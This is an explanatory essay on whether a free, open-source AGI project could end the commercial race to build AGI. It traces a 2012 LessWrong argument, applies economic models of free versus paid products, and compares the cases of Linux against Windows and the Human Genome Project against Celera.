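# Could an open-source AGI project win the race against closed commercial developers?

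## What is the argument that an open project could end the race by winning it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Several companies are trying to build one, and each has reason to hurry because the first to succeed could expect enormous profits. People who study the risks of AI have long worried that a developer afraid of coming second may cut short the testing that would show whether its system is safe. One proposed solution is for a project that gives its system away to win the race. According to this incentive argument, once a free AGI exists, companies will no longer have a profit motive to race to build another.

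A fairly complete version of the argument appeared in August 2012 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and the risks of AI. The writer was thinking of software like the Linux operating system, which began as a volunteer effort and which anyone may copy and change. AI has since developed differently, and the word "open" now has several quite different meanings.

### What "open" means

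Today's AI models consist mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that a training program gradually adjusts until the model does well on its training data. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one multiplication). A closed developer is a company that keeps its weights and methods secret and sells access to the model. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run it, whether or not the maker has published the data and training code.

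Open source is a stronger condition because the release must also include what people need to study, change and rebuild the system, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A year later, Gabriel Toscano of Duke University led a conference session on what model makers mean by "open". The Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) reports that people still understood the term inconsistently.

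Most of the well-known "open" models of 2026 fall short of that definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen open releases and found none that supplied the required account of the data. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but as the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out, that does not make them open-source AI.

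Outsiders often don't know why a developer publishes a model's weights but withholds its training data, and the Open Source Initiative counts the lack of an explanation as a reason for mistrust. Some reasons are easy to guess. Training sets contain a great deal of text and imagery copyrighted by others, so publishing them invites lawsuits, and the choice and mixture of data is one of the things a competitor would most like to copy. The weights alone also give many users what they want, a model they can run without depending on one vendor.

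An open project is one that commits to publishing its system for free use, whoever funds it. The money might come from volunteers, a charity, a state, or a company with something else to sell. For example, a chip maker could profit from giving away an AI model, because models and chips are complements, meaning that people buy more chips when models get cheaper.

### Three senses of winning

"Winning" can mean that an open project reaches AGI first, that it stays ahead afterwards, or that its rivals give up. In the incentive argument, the goal is for rivals to give up, and reaching AGI first is the means. But one of these outcomes can happen without the others.

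An open project could be first and lose its lead within months, because it publishes what its rivals need to catch up. They can copy its methods or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. (Distillation works against closed developers too, since anyone who buys access can collect outputs.) Other things being equal, staying ahead is therefore harder for an open project than for a secretive one.

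An open project may not need to stay ahead, though. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given date, and the lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and the first open model reaching it. If the lag is short and customers find the free system good enough, companies at the frontier could lose their profits to a project that never led. Rivals might even give up before anyone has built an AGI if they expect a free one to appear soon after their own.

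It is also hard to tell which project is first. The public frontier excludes unreleased systems, so an open project could publish the first AGI that the world sees when a company already had one running in-house. The hurried development that an open win is meant to prevent would then already have happened.

### The 2012 thread

News that a start-up named Vicarious had raised $15 million in August 2012 prompted the argument. The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012) described the company as a developer of image-recognition software. A LessWrong link post, *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M* (2012), quoted the company's more ambitious statement that it was building software that "thinks and learns like a human". The lead investor was Good Ventures, the investment firm of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which planned to donate its profits to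 a foundation. The venture-capital firm Founders Fund also invested.

On 22 August the user lincolnquirk started a LessWrong discussion titled *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. lincolnquirk asked readers to imagine that the Vicarious round set off a wave of similar investments totalling $450 million over ten years, or thirty rounds of the same size. If a third of that money went to basic research on AGI capabilities, it would pay for about 1,500 person-years of work, or $100,000 per person-year. Any project that could show something resembling progress would easily raise enough for a few hundred more. lincolnquirk thought this was close to the worst case if AGI was possible with the knowledge of the time, because a lot of well-paid people would be working towards it with no strong incentive to make it safe. lincolnquirk also quoted a comment on the technology forum Hacker News predicting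 that whoever got this right would own "the first two trillion dollar company", then asked whether anyone could turn public perception around, reduce the number of capable researchers, or find some other approach.

The first reply was that 1,500 person-years is not much. Roughly 10,000 researchers already worked in fields related to AI, so the world was producing at least 10,000 person-years every year and had probably produced about 150,000 in all. For the start-ups to matter as much as everything else put together, each year of their work would have to be worth a hundred years of other people's. Another participant objected that most of this research had little to do with AGI, and a third answered that machine learning seemed to be uncovering general ways of learning and reasoning. The third was right, since today's leading systems come out of machine learning, but the imagined wave of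 funding was far too small.

The discussion then turned partly to sabotage, which most of those who replied rejected, some because they thought it was wrong and others because it would discredit everyone who warned about AI. One commenter argued that sabotage would only drive projects into secrecy, and offered legal alternatives. (This was very probably Epiphany, who had opened several discussions that month about LessWrong's membership and growth, subjects that come up again in these comments.) Programmers could refuse to work on unsafe AGI, or publicity could make a risky project an embarrassment to its owners. Somebody could patent every conceivable AGI design, though the commenter listed many flaws in this idea. Another alternative was for the "good guys" to build AGI before the companies did, through an open-source project.

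Broken into steps, the case for that last idea in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* looks like this:

1. An open-source AGI that arrives first fills the market niche, free of charge.
2. A company that still wants to sell an AGI must then build one so much better that customers will pay for it, or fail as a business.
3. Anybody can influence an open project, and that includes people who understand the risks.
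4. People who work on open-source software tend to be philanthropic, and will listen to warnings more readily than a risk-taking capitalist will.
5. Open-source groups may be willing to merge, especially if the future depends on it, whereas companies mostly act in their own interest and work separately.
6. Altruistic programmers might leave their present projects and join, once someone convinced them that AI mattered more.
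7. Programmers who are free to do things properly may finish sooner than a company with a short-term culture, whose rushed code brings delays, recalls and fresh starts.

The commenter concluded from the last three that an open project had a good chance of reaching AGI first, and from the first two that capitalists would then stop seeing AGI as "a juicy target". The commenter expected the people who took part to make an open-source AGI safe, and did not think it would be safe in itself.

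The evidence is thin, and the commenter hedges most of the argument with "probably" and "may". The claim about deadlines rests on a remark by a Microsoft employee who believed that Linux would eventually win. Even if Linux did win large parts of the computer market, it is a better example of catching up than of getting there first. Its developers reimplemented the design of Unix, an operating system that had existed for two decades, whereas an AGI project in 2012 had no working AGI to imitate.

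The same thread contains a much shorter version, which links to the long one. The commenter argues that if there is a big enough AI project, "especially if it will be released as freeware", others won't work on a rival, because that would be a high-risk investment with a low return. This argument differs from the long version in two ways. First, it depends on what investors expect rather than on a free AGI already existing, so a large, credible project could deter them years earlier. (The commenter also proposed making the threat explicit, with a pledge by programmers to build a free competitor to any unsafe project.) Second, it refers to freeware, which is software that costs nothing but whose code may be secret, rather than open source. A closed company that gave away an AGI and made its money from advertising would fit the short version, but would not give careful outsiders the hoped-for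 influence over the work.

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt (2012) had already discussed open-source AGI in February of the same year. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, they argued that developers could make an AGI more likely to be friendly to humans, even though nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee it. The thread added the claim that an open-source AGI, simply by existing, would change the incentives of everyone else in the market.

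### What each premise has to carry

The claims about the filled niche and the much better rival are economic, and they imply a limit on what companies can charge. Suppose that the free system does a piece of work worth $100 to a customer and a company's system does it in a way worth $110. Leaving aside the cost of running either, the customer will pay the company at most $10, however much the company spent on development. If the free system is expensive to run or serves some customers badly, the niche is not full, and companies still have a market and keep competing. The advantage of a slightly better system may also be worth much more than $10, for example to a bank whose competitors all use the free one. In that case, companies would keep racing to build something better than the free AGI.

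Openness itself creates a further difficulty. A company that wants to improve on a published AGI can start with the free system and pay only for the improvement. Publication therefore lowers both the reward for a second AGI and the cost of building it, but the comment covers only the reward. The incentive argument depends on which falls further, and that is an empirical question.

The argument also depends on the racers wanting money, and some may have other motives. Shulman (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, had already pointed out that a lead in AI might translate into overwhelming military advantage, which gives states a reason to race. A government with that motive still wants a better system than the free AGI, because its adversaries can download the free one too. So even if both economic premises hold, the open project would remove only commercial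 developers from the race, along with any military projects that depend on them for technology.

Merging, altruism and freedom from deadlines are reasons to expect the open project to be fast. If they are mistaken, a company gets to AGI first, and the economic premises don't apply when they matter most, because there is no free AGI yet. A free AGI might still come later and reduce the winner's profits, but that would be too late to stop the winner from rushing. The short version of the argument is less vulnerable to this problem, because it only requires investors to believe that a free rival will follow soon enough to spoil their returns, even if it isn't first.

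The premise about deadlines also seems at odds with the fear that started the discussion. People worry about a race because a developer who skips safety work seems likely to finish sooner, whereas the commenter assumes that haste slows a company down. Both could be true, since skipping tests saves time and sloppy code wastes it, but then the argument depends on which effect is larger, and the comment gives no estimate of either. The commenter did recognize that competing with a business might make the open-source programmers rush too, and suggested telling customers to wait for the free and better-tested version.

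The remaining claims are about who takes part. The race could end even if they are false, since a free AGI from careless people would fill the niche just as well as one from careful people. But the world could then be left with a single, dominant, unsafe system. A project open to anybody is open to people who care only about speed, and in open-source software, those who lose an argument can copy the code and develop it separately. If they dislike the project's safeguards (training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks), they can try to remove them. Careful contributors can therefore influence the main project but can't control what others do with their copies.

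Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) turned this into an argument against openness. It describes a race between Dr. Good, who spends years testing an AI before using it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. If they are otherwise evenly matched, Dr. Amoral wins, because building without precautions is quicker. The hope was that Dr. Good would have the advantage of working with all the best researchers, but Alexander objects that publishing their results gives Dr. Amoral the benefit of their work. An open project could attract careful people, which the LessWrong commenter had in mind, but careless people could also take its work, which was Alexander's concern. The 2012 comment deals with the second possibility only briefly, by saying that thieves would soon get hold of a closed AGI's code anyway.

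Today's usual form of openness, in which a company publishes only a model's weights, further weakens the premise about influence. Outsiders receive the model after its makers have made all the important decisions, and the Open Source Initiative observes that those decisions become the defaults for everyone downstream. Such a release could fill the niche, as the economic premises require, but it would give people who understand the risks very little say in how the system was developed.

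### A program that people write, or a model that machines train

Most of the 2012 discussion assumes that AGI will be a program and that people will write it. The opening post measures progress in person-years. To estimate how many people a campaign against unsafe AGI would have to reach, the commenter looked up the number of programmers in the United States, which was between 1.2 and 1.45 million. Another participant, influenced by the open-source AGI project OpenCog, pictured a system with a huge number of reasoning techniques that would try them all on an unfamiliar problem until something worked. On this view, the hard part would be finding a data format that all the techniques could share and balancing the modules against one another. Others argued over whether general intelligence might grow out of driverless-car software as engineers added more modules, and one of them doubted that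 a driving module would make a conversation module any easier to write.

If AGI were like that, volunteers would be well suited to building it. They could divide the modules among themselves, write each one on an ordinary computer, and copy the finished program for almost nothing. One reply in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* said that existing software projects were a poor analogy for AGI, but the writer was thinking of how dangerous the finished system would be. Nobody discussed what it would cost to make.

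The leading systems of 2026 are built differently. People still write the code that defines a model and runs its training, increasingly with the help of AI, but most of what the model can do comes from the training itself, which takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. This weakens several of the premises. Merging two open-source groups doubles the number of people, but the merged group may still have no cluster. Altruistic programmers can give up their evenings and weekends, but somebody still has to buy the chips and the electricity. A project that rents computing time by the hour has a budget and a schedule, much as a company does, so its freedom from deadlines is doubtful too.

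An AGI also differs from Linux as a product. Each use of a large model takes computing power, so an AGI that is free to download would still cost money to run, whereas Linux is nearly free to use. A volunteer who finds a fault in an ordinary program can read the source, correct a line and submit the change, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. To change a model's behaviour, people usually train it further, and to rebuild it they need the data and code that most open-weight releases leave out.

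The commenter barely addressed resources, suggesting only that programmers, who tend to earn well, might contribute some money. An open project at today's scale needs a backer that can supply the computers. Mozilla gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. This project was fully open, and it depended on hardware that no group of volunteers could have supplied.

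## Would a free AGI, or the threat of one, remove the reason to build a rival?

A company thinking of building a second AGI would compare what it could earn with what it would have to spend. If a free AGI is already available, customers will pay only for what the company's system does better, and only until the free system catches up. A company that wants profit should therefore enter the market only if:

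*users × monthly value of the advantage × months of lead > development cost*

The value of the advantage is what a typical user would pay to have the company's system instead of the free one. The company's lead in months is the same as the free system's lag.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company expects 100 million users and a four-month lead, and that its system would cost $3 billion to develop. If its advantage over the free system is worth $5 a month to each user, the company can earn $2 billion and stays out. If the advantage is worth $20 a month, the company can earn $8 billion and enters. It breaks even at $7.50 a month. An open project can keep the company out by improving the free system, which shrinks the advantage, or by catching up sooner, which shortens the lead. With a one-month lead, even the $20 advantage brings in only $2 billion.

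The condition assumes that everyone pays the full value of the advantage, which overstates the company's revenue. Suppose the keenest user would pay $20 extra, the least keen would pay nothing, and the rest are spread evenly in between. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $10 extra, which half of the users accept. That brings in $2 billion in four months, so the company stays out.

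In other respects the condition is too strict. A company that has spent $2.5 billion of its $3 billion when the free AGI appears needs only another $500 million to finish, and even the $5 advantage justifies that. So a free AGI that arrives when its rivals are nearly done may not stop them. A company can also plan a series of improved versions, each with its own lead, and stay in business as long as each one pays for itself.

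### Free weights still cost money to run

Even if the weights were free, running the AGI would take chips and electricity, so most users would probably pay a company to host it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) points out that Alibaba already publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also sells access to copies it hosts.

Customers will therefore compare the cost of running the free AGI with the price of a rival, and a company can profit if its system is cheaper to run. Suppose the free AGI costs $15 a month per user to run and the company's system costs $9. If users also think the company's system is worth $5 a month more, the company can charge up to $20 and keep $11 of it. Over four months, 100 million users would bring in $4.4 billion after running costs, enough to justify the $3 billion. The $5 advantage alone would have brought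 in only $2 billion. If the free system were cheaper to run, the difference would reduce the company's margin instead.

On the other hand, companies could earn money from AGI without developing their own. One with unusually efficient computers could host the free weights at a profit. This supports the incentive argument, since a company with a decent hosting business has less to gain from a risky development project. The profits would be modest, though, because every other company could host the same weights and compete on price.

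### When a paid product survives a free one

*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, an economics paper by Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006), models a similar contest between Windows and Linux. Microsoft prices Windows to maximise profit, while Linux is always free. New buyers arrive in every period and each chooses one of the two operating systems. A system becomes more valuable as its user base grows, because users report faults and outside programmers write more software for it. Past users gradually stop counting towards that base. The model assumes that Windows starts ahead, that an extra copy costs Microsoft nothing to make, and that Linux gains more from each user than Windows does.

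In this model Microsoft's price is

*p = b × (1 − q)*

where *b* is how much more the keenest buyer values Windows than Linux, and *q* is the share of new buyers that Microsoft wants to win. As in the entry condition, the seller can charge only for the difference between the products. If Linux becomes as good as Windows, *b* is zero and nobody will pay anything.

Even so, Windows survives under a wide range of assumptions, however quickly Linux learns from its users. Microsoft charges less today than it could, which keeps enough people on Windows for the product to stay ahead and earn money later. If Microsoft took the largest profit available in each period, Linux would replace Windows. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat conclude that enthusiasts for open source have overrated the "swarm" of volunteers, which can't plan prices years ahead as a company can.

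Windows does leave the market if past users stop counting toward its user base so quickly that Microsoft couldn't keep that base large enough even by giving Windows away. It also leaves if some buyers will choose Linux whatever Windows costs, and either there are enough of them or Linux improves fast enough. A fixed development cost in every period makes Microsoft's exit more likely. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat also describe a model by Bitzer (2000), in which the seller is more likely to stop development the more similar the two products are, because competition pushes the price below what the seller needs to cover its costs.

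There is a little evidence that committed buyers help open-source software compete. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat compared 22 countries and found that Linux sold better relative to Windows on servers in the ten where government organisations promoted open-source software, after allowing for income and software piracy. But the sample is small, and governments may have promoted Linux where it was already popular.

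In the incentive argument, the free product comes first, which reverses the starting position. If the model starts with the free system ahead, the company is much worse off than Microsoft was. Buyers prefer the free system even when the company charges nothing, so the company never gets the users who would improve its product. On these assumptions, the 2012 commenter was right that a free AGI would fill the niche.

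In this model, quality comes entirely from use. That leaves out research, which is how an AI company would expect to overtake a free AGI. An open project may also learn less from its users than Linux does. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer doesn't see where it fails, whereas a closed developer can see every request that reaches its servers. Some users do publish their work, and Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of the Qwen models. But a derivative adapts the model to somebody's purpose and doesn't necessarily improve the original.

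### Can free inventions crowd out paid research?

*Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002; journal version 2003) examines research directly. In its model of a whole economy, firms invent products, patent them and sell them for more than they cost to make. Philanthropists invent other products and give the designs away, so those products sell at production cost. The model favors philanthropy by assuming that philanthropists take no workers away from other activities and that their inventions make later inventions cheaper for everyone.

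When more philanthropists offer free products, people spend a smaller share of their income on patented ones, because the free products are cheaper. Inventing patented products then becomes less profitable, so firms do less research. In the long run, the economy can lose more inventions from firms than it gains from philanthropists.

Saint-Paul finds that philanthropy always lowers long-run growth when firms charge less than about 1.7 times the cost of production. In one example, an economy that would otherwise grow by 1% a year loses 0.38 percentage points of growth for each extra unit of philanthropic research. A unit is about one philanthropist for every hundred other workers, based on the model's growth equation. In an extreme case, firms stop inventing and all new products come from philanthropists.

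Saint-Paul treats crowding out as a drawback of philanthropy, but somebody who wants to end a race between companies would be aiming for it. The model somewhat supports the idea that free products can discourage more research than they replace. The 70% figure is not a reliable guide, though, because the imaginary company above, which charges $20 for a service that costs $9 to run, has a markup of 122%. At markups that high, philanthropy may raise long-run growth instead.

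Timing is a bigger problem. In this model, philanthropy always raises growth in the short run, because the free inventions arrive immediately while the loss of paid research builds up later. If the race to AGI lasts only a few years, it may end before much of that loss occurs, and an open project would then add to the total effort.

Saint-Paul's main model also leaves out direct competition between a free product and a paid version of the same thing, which is what a rival AGI would be. An extension adds it. If a free version exists, a firm with a better version can't charge its usual markup and earns less than it would from an entirely new product. Firms that can choose what to work on will therefore all choose new products. Customers may end up with a mediocre free product because nobody finds it worthwhile to invent a better one.

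For AGI, the second effect might be acceptable, since the world would have a somewhat worse system but a slower race. The first is more worrying because, once a free AGI exists, an "entirely new product" might well be a system that does things no human can do. Companies might then give up on AGI and race to build something more powerful.

### Research incentives that survive openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses Saint-Paul's result and lists several reasons for doing research that would remain if nobody could keep an idea to themselves. Copying takes time and effort, so whoever has an idea first still has a short monopoly, which is the "months of lead" in the entry condition. Firms also do research to keep up their own skills, since a firm with no researchers may be unable to use what others publish.

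An invention may also make something the inventor already owns more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to reach ore it couldn't extract before. Other mining companies can copy the technique, but the first one still profits from its own ore. Similarly, a company with large data centres, or many customers for other software, can profit from better AI even if it sells none, so the prospect of competing with a free AGI does little to discourage it from building its own.

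Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation and raises their market value, so companies that want the best researchers have to let them. This gives companies a reason to do open research but no particular reason to build a closed rival, so it doesn't count against the incentive argument.

Bostrom thinks that a philanthropist who funds AI research would probably speed up progress more by making the research open, at least if it concerns theory or better methods. He is less confident about a particular product that competes directly with commercial ones. An open AGI would be such a product, so crowding out rivals is most plausible in this case. But the project would also publish theory and methods along the way, which would help everyone else go faster.

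He also suggests that openness could weaken the race even if it doesn't reduce anyone's sales. Developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI, even if someone else builds it first, have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. A company could lose its market to a free AGI and still benefit from using it, though that might not satisfy its shareholders.

### Publishing helps the rival win customers

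Xu and colleagues built an economic model specifically for AI. An incumbent developer supplies a general-purpose AI model to a firm that adapts it into a product, such as a coding assistant. In the second period, a newcomer offers another AI model, and the firm decides whether to switch. The incumbent chooses its fee and how open to be.

Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, so the firm invests more in its product and attracts more users. But some of what the incumbent publishes, such as tools and details of the model's design, also makes the newcomer's model easier to adapt. The firm's experience with the incumbent's model gives it a reason to stay, because in the basic version of the economic model that experience is useless with any other AI model. When both developers charge the same fee in the second period, the firm stays only if its experience saves it at least as much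 work as the published material would save it after a switch. For example, if experience cuts the work of adapting the incumbent's model by a third and published material cuts the work of adapting the newcomer's by half, the firm leaves.

The incumbent has three sensible strategies, depending on how much experience matters. If it matters little, the incumbent publishes everything, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave. If it matters more, the incumbent withholds some material to keep the customer and still charges the high fee. If it matters a great deal, the incumbent can lower the fee and open up somewhat, because a customer that uses the model heavily becomes reluctant to leave.

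An open project can't use the last two strategies in full, because it has promised to publish everything. Xu and colleagues assume, rather than show, that an incumbent that publishes everything loses the customer, even if it charges the low fee from the start. If experience with the free AGI were very valuable, users might stay with it anyway. In an extension where the newcomer must pay to enter, however, the incumbent can keep the newcomer out when the entry cost is moderate, unless a rule forces the incumbent to publish everything.

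This counts against the incentive argument, because openness here attracts the competitor it was supposed to discourage. But the incumbent in this analysis charges a fee, so a newcomer can charge one too. A newcomer that has to match a price of zero may win many customers but earn nothing from them. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two AI models are equally capable and that nobody spends money on research. Their results therefore show how openness affects customers' choice between comparable models, but provide much less evidence about whether a company would spend billions to build a better one.

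### The programmers' pledge

The short version of the 2012 argument requires only that companies expect a free AGI. In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, the commenter proposed asking people who worked on free software such as Firefox and Open Office whether they would drop their projects and build a safe, free AGI if a company started an AGI project without enough precautions. If enough of them agreed, somebody could tell the company that "100,000 programmers have said they'll rise up against you" by giving away a safer competitor. The commenter expected the company to conclude that it would go out of business, and to take precautions to protect its investment.

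Economists call this entry deterrence, which means making a market look unprofitable before a competitor commits money to it. Such threats often fail because carrying them out would hurt whoever made them. For example, an established firm can threaten a newcomer with a price war, but starting one after the newcomer has arrived would lose the firm money. The newcomer knows this and ignores the threat.

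The pledge is stronger in this respect. The programmers don't need to make a profit, and the arrival of a dangerous project would give them more reason to act than they had when they signed. A company might well believe that they would want to carry out the threat, but it would have more reason to doubt that they could, or that many would turn up. Leaving a project to work unpaid on AGI would demand far more of the signatories than signing a survey did, and each can hope that the other 99,999 will manage without them.

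The commenter foresaw some of these difficulties. Signatories could explain on a public wall why they cared, to persuade companies that they were serious. The organisers would keep everyone's contact details, write down clear safety standards, and prepare compelling reasons to switch, because people would be slow to leave what they were doing. The commenter also accepted that companies would have to find the plan for the free AGI feasible.

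That last requirement is the hardest to meet. The programmers start only after they learn of an unsafe project, so they are behind from the beginning. With the $20 advantage in the earlier example, the company recovers its $3 billion after six weeks of sales, so the free competitor would have to appear within those six weeks to make the project unprofitable. Until then, the company could probably charge far more than $20 because customers would have no free AGI to use instead.

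Even a small doubt about whether the programmers will deliver also weakens the threat. Suppose the company would have a one-month lead if the programmers kept their promise and a twelve-month lead if they didn't. At $2 billion a month, it would earn $2 billion in the first case and $24 billion in the second. A company that decides by average returns would stay out only if it were more than 95% sure that the programmers would deliver. A cautious investor might stay out with less certainty, but people who fund attempts at AGI are used to taking large risks.

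The commenter also suggested asking the signatories for money. To raise $3 billion, 100,000 people would have to give $30,000 each. Some programmers could afford that, but asking them for it is very different from asking them to sign a survey.

The threat would be more credible if an open project already had its computers and staff, and had published a system only a few months behind the frontier. Companies would then know it could produce a competitor, and would only need to believe that it would carry on. Published weights can't be recalled, which Xu and colleagues treat as a credible commitment to remain at least that open. But this commitment covers only what the project has already released. Bostrom points out that a policy of openness that a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share advanced AI later. To make a promise of future releases credible too, a project could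 put its money in a trust that is allowed to pay only for published systems, or sign contracts that oblige it to publish.

Governments and large firms could also help by promising in advance to use the free system, which would leave a company with fewer potential buyers. In the Windows model, committed buyers are one of the few things that can drive out a seller who plans ahead. The 2012 commenter suggested a weaker form of this, asking customers to wait for the free version.

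Companies can also try to influence what people expect. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat argue that Microsoft had reason to spread doubt about Linux, because buyers who look ahead care how good each product will be in future. They quote its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, asking in 2003 who would take over a part of Linux if its lead developer chose to do something else in life. A company facing the pledge could ask a similar question with more justification, because Linux already existed and the promised AGI does not.

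Unlike an ordinary open project, the pledge gives companies a reason to be careful. It applies only to unsafe projects, so a company can keep its market by taking precautions. If a free AGI were coming whatever companies did, careful companies would lose their sales along with careless ones. But the pledge works only if outsiders can tell which projects are unsafe, and a company that feared it, like one that feared sabotage, would have a reason to hide what it was doing.

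### Rivals that a free AGI would not stop

A company that builds on the free AGI has lower costs as well as a lower reward. If building on it cuts the cost of development from $3 billion to $1 billion, the $5 advantage in the first example is enough to cover that cost, because it still brings in $2 billion.

In most cases the reward would probably still fall by more than the cost. Suppose that without a free AGI, users would pay $100 a month for the company's system. Four months of sales would bring in $40 billion, for a profit of $37 billion after the $3 billion of development. With the free AGI, the profit is $1 billion. The company still enters the race, so this conclusion is weaker than that of the 2012 argument, but the smaller profit should attract less investment. The remaining companies might still rush, because with only four months in which to earn anything, a company that launches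 a month late loses a quarter of its sales.

A licence might prevent some of this. Saint-Paul describes open source as giving users the code on condition that they make their own improvements free. Some software licences do require this of anyone who distributes a changed version. A company that obeyed such a licence would have to publish its improved AGI, so it would have almost no lead to sell. But it could still build a separate system by distilling the free one or by studying it and reusing its ideas, and either would be hard to prove.

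The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because AGI may never be so good that users stop wanting a better one. Most people who have a free word processor don't need a better one, but a system that does scientific research or designs computer chips could go on becoming more useful for a long time, and each improvement could be worth much more than $20 a month to some users. In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, the value of either operating system has no upper limit, but only additional users can raise it. If research can raise it too, the open project will have to match each new paid system as well as today's, for as long as companies can find investors.

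Some developers wouldn't need customers, because they could keep their AGI to themselves and use it to run their own business. Bostrom notes that even brief possession of an idea can be profitable to somebody who trades on it, for instance by being the first to know that a new technology has become feasible. A trading firm that made an extra $1 billion a month from a better AGI would earn $4 billion over a four-month lead, more than the $3 billion it spent. The free AGI reduces that profit only to the extent that other traders use it to compete.

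The same goes for governments that want a military lead, and for anyone else who wants power more than money. They may spend far more than they could recover from sales, and they could start from the published weights of a free AGI.

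## What have companies done when a free rival appeared?

If the incentive argument is right, once a free product is good enough, prices should fall to about the cost of supplying it, and companies should stop paying to develop competitors. Three cases help test this prediction. Linux competed with Windows, a public project competed with a company to sequence the human genome, and since January 2025 AI companies have faced open-weight models not far behind their own.

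### Linux and Windows

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released Linux in 1991. It now runs most web servers, and in November 2017 it ran all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers. It has never been widely used on desktop computers, even though it has been free for thirty years. Counts of web traffic in the mid-2020s put Linux on about 4% of desktops and Windows on about 70%.

Most of the companies that gave up sold Unix, the older operating system whose design Linux copied. Sun Microsystems, once a leading seller of Unix servers, published most of the code for Solaris, its version of Unix, in 2005 and sold itself to Oracle five years later. Hewlett Packard Enterprise ended support for its own Unix at the end of 2025. Unix sellers lost business partly because of cheap servers with ordinary PC chips, but Linux was the obvious operating system for those servers, and customers could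 move their Unix programs to it without much rewriting. The incentive argument predicted well where the free product was a close substitute.

Windows was harder to replace on the desktop. People bought computers with Windows already installed, and many of their programs ran only on Windows. When small, cheap laptops running Linux appeared in 2007, Microsoft offered their makers an old version of Windows at a steep discount, and Linux soon lost most of that market. Giving up some profit now to keep users is the strategy that works best in Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model. Microsoft continued to develop Windows and earn billions of dollars a year from it.

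Other companies made money from Linux itself. Red Hat gave away the code and sold subscriptions to tested versions, security fixes and support, and IBM bought it for about $34 billion in 2019. Cloud companies, including Microsoft, rent out computers that run Linux. In 2019 a Microsoft engineer disclosed that the company's cloud customers were using Linux more than Windows.

Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, expects AI to develop in the same way. In *We Have No Moat* (2025), he predicts that once capable models are free, "the value will move up the stack" to whoever offers the best security and the easiest products to use. That would support the incentive argument, because a company that earns its money higher up the stack has little reason to build its own model. But the shift was slow for operating systems. Sun stayed independent for nineteen years after the first release of Linux,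 and a race to AGI could be over long before a similar shift had any effect.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to read the complete sequence of human DNA by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to post what they found on an open website within 24 hours. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, which intended to finish in three years and sell access to the data. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project continued until April 2003.

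Competition from Celera sped up the public Human Genome Project. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, describes how the project moved its deadline forward two years, to 2003, and promised an early draft, although it had previously aimed for a near-perfect sequence. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* reports that the project also asked for more money to speed up the work. Sequencing technology was improving anyway, so Celera may not deserve credit for the full two years. Still, this effect runs in the opposite direction from the incentive argument, in which the open project slows the company down.

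Celera also entered the market despite the prospect of a free genome. Its backers funded the work knowing that the public project would publish everything, and its customers knew it too. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the data, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Williams quotes Venter's explanation of why three drug companies signed up for something that would be free in two years: "They didn't want to wait for it." They got only a small part of the genome early. Celera sequenced 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data, about 6%, before the public project did. The subscription had other attractions, such as mouse and rat DNA, but the prices show how much a short lead can be worth to a business with competitors of its own.

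The free data eventually destroyed Celera's database business. *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* (Pollack, 2005) reported that the company's revenue peaked at $121 million in the year to June 2002, mostly from subscriptions. Three years later, Celera expected about $30 million. It had already turned to developing drugs, and in 2005 it closed the database and donated the sequences to a public one. Celera had taken in hundreds of millions of dollars from subscriptions, according to *Dueling Databases* (Agres), but it was still losing money when it stopped selling the data. Its sister company, Applied Biosystems, sold laboratory equipment and genetic tests, and its executives hoped that giving the data away would lead scientists to order more tests.

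So the argument's prediction about prices came true, but only after the race. Investors in another company might have learned from Celera's losses. Francis Collins, who led the public project, told Agres that he would be surprised if anyone planned another business around selling such basic data. Celera's own investors had no such example to learn from, and investors in a second AGI might not have one either.

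Williams mainly studied whether Celera's restrictions held back later research. Academics could use Celera's data free of charge for non-commercial work, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on a gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, in 2002 or 2003. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

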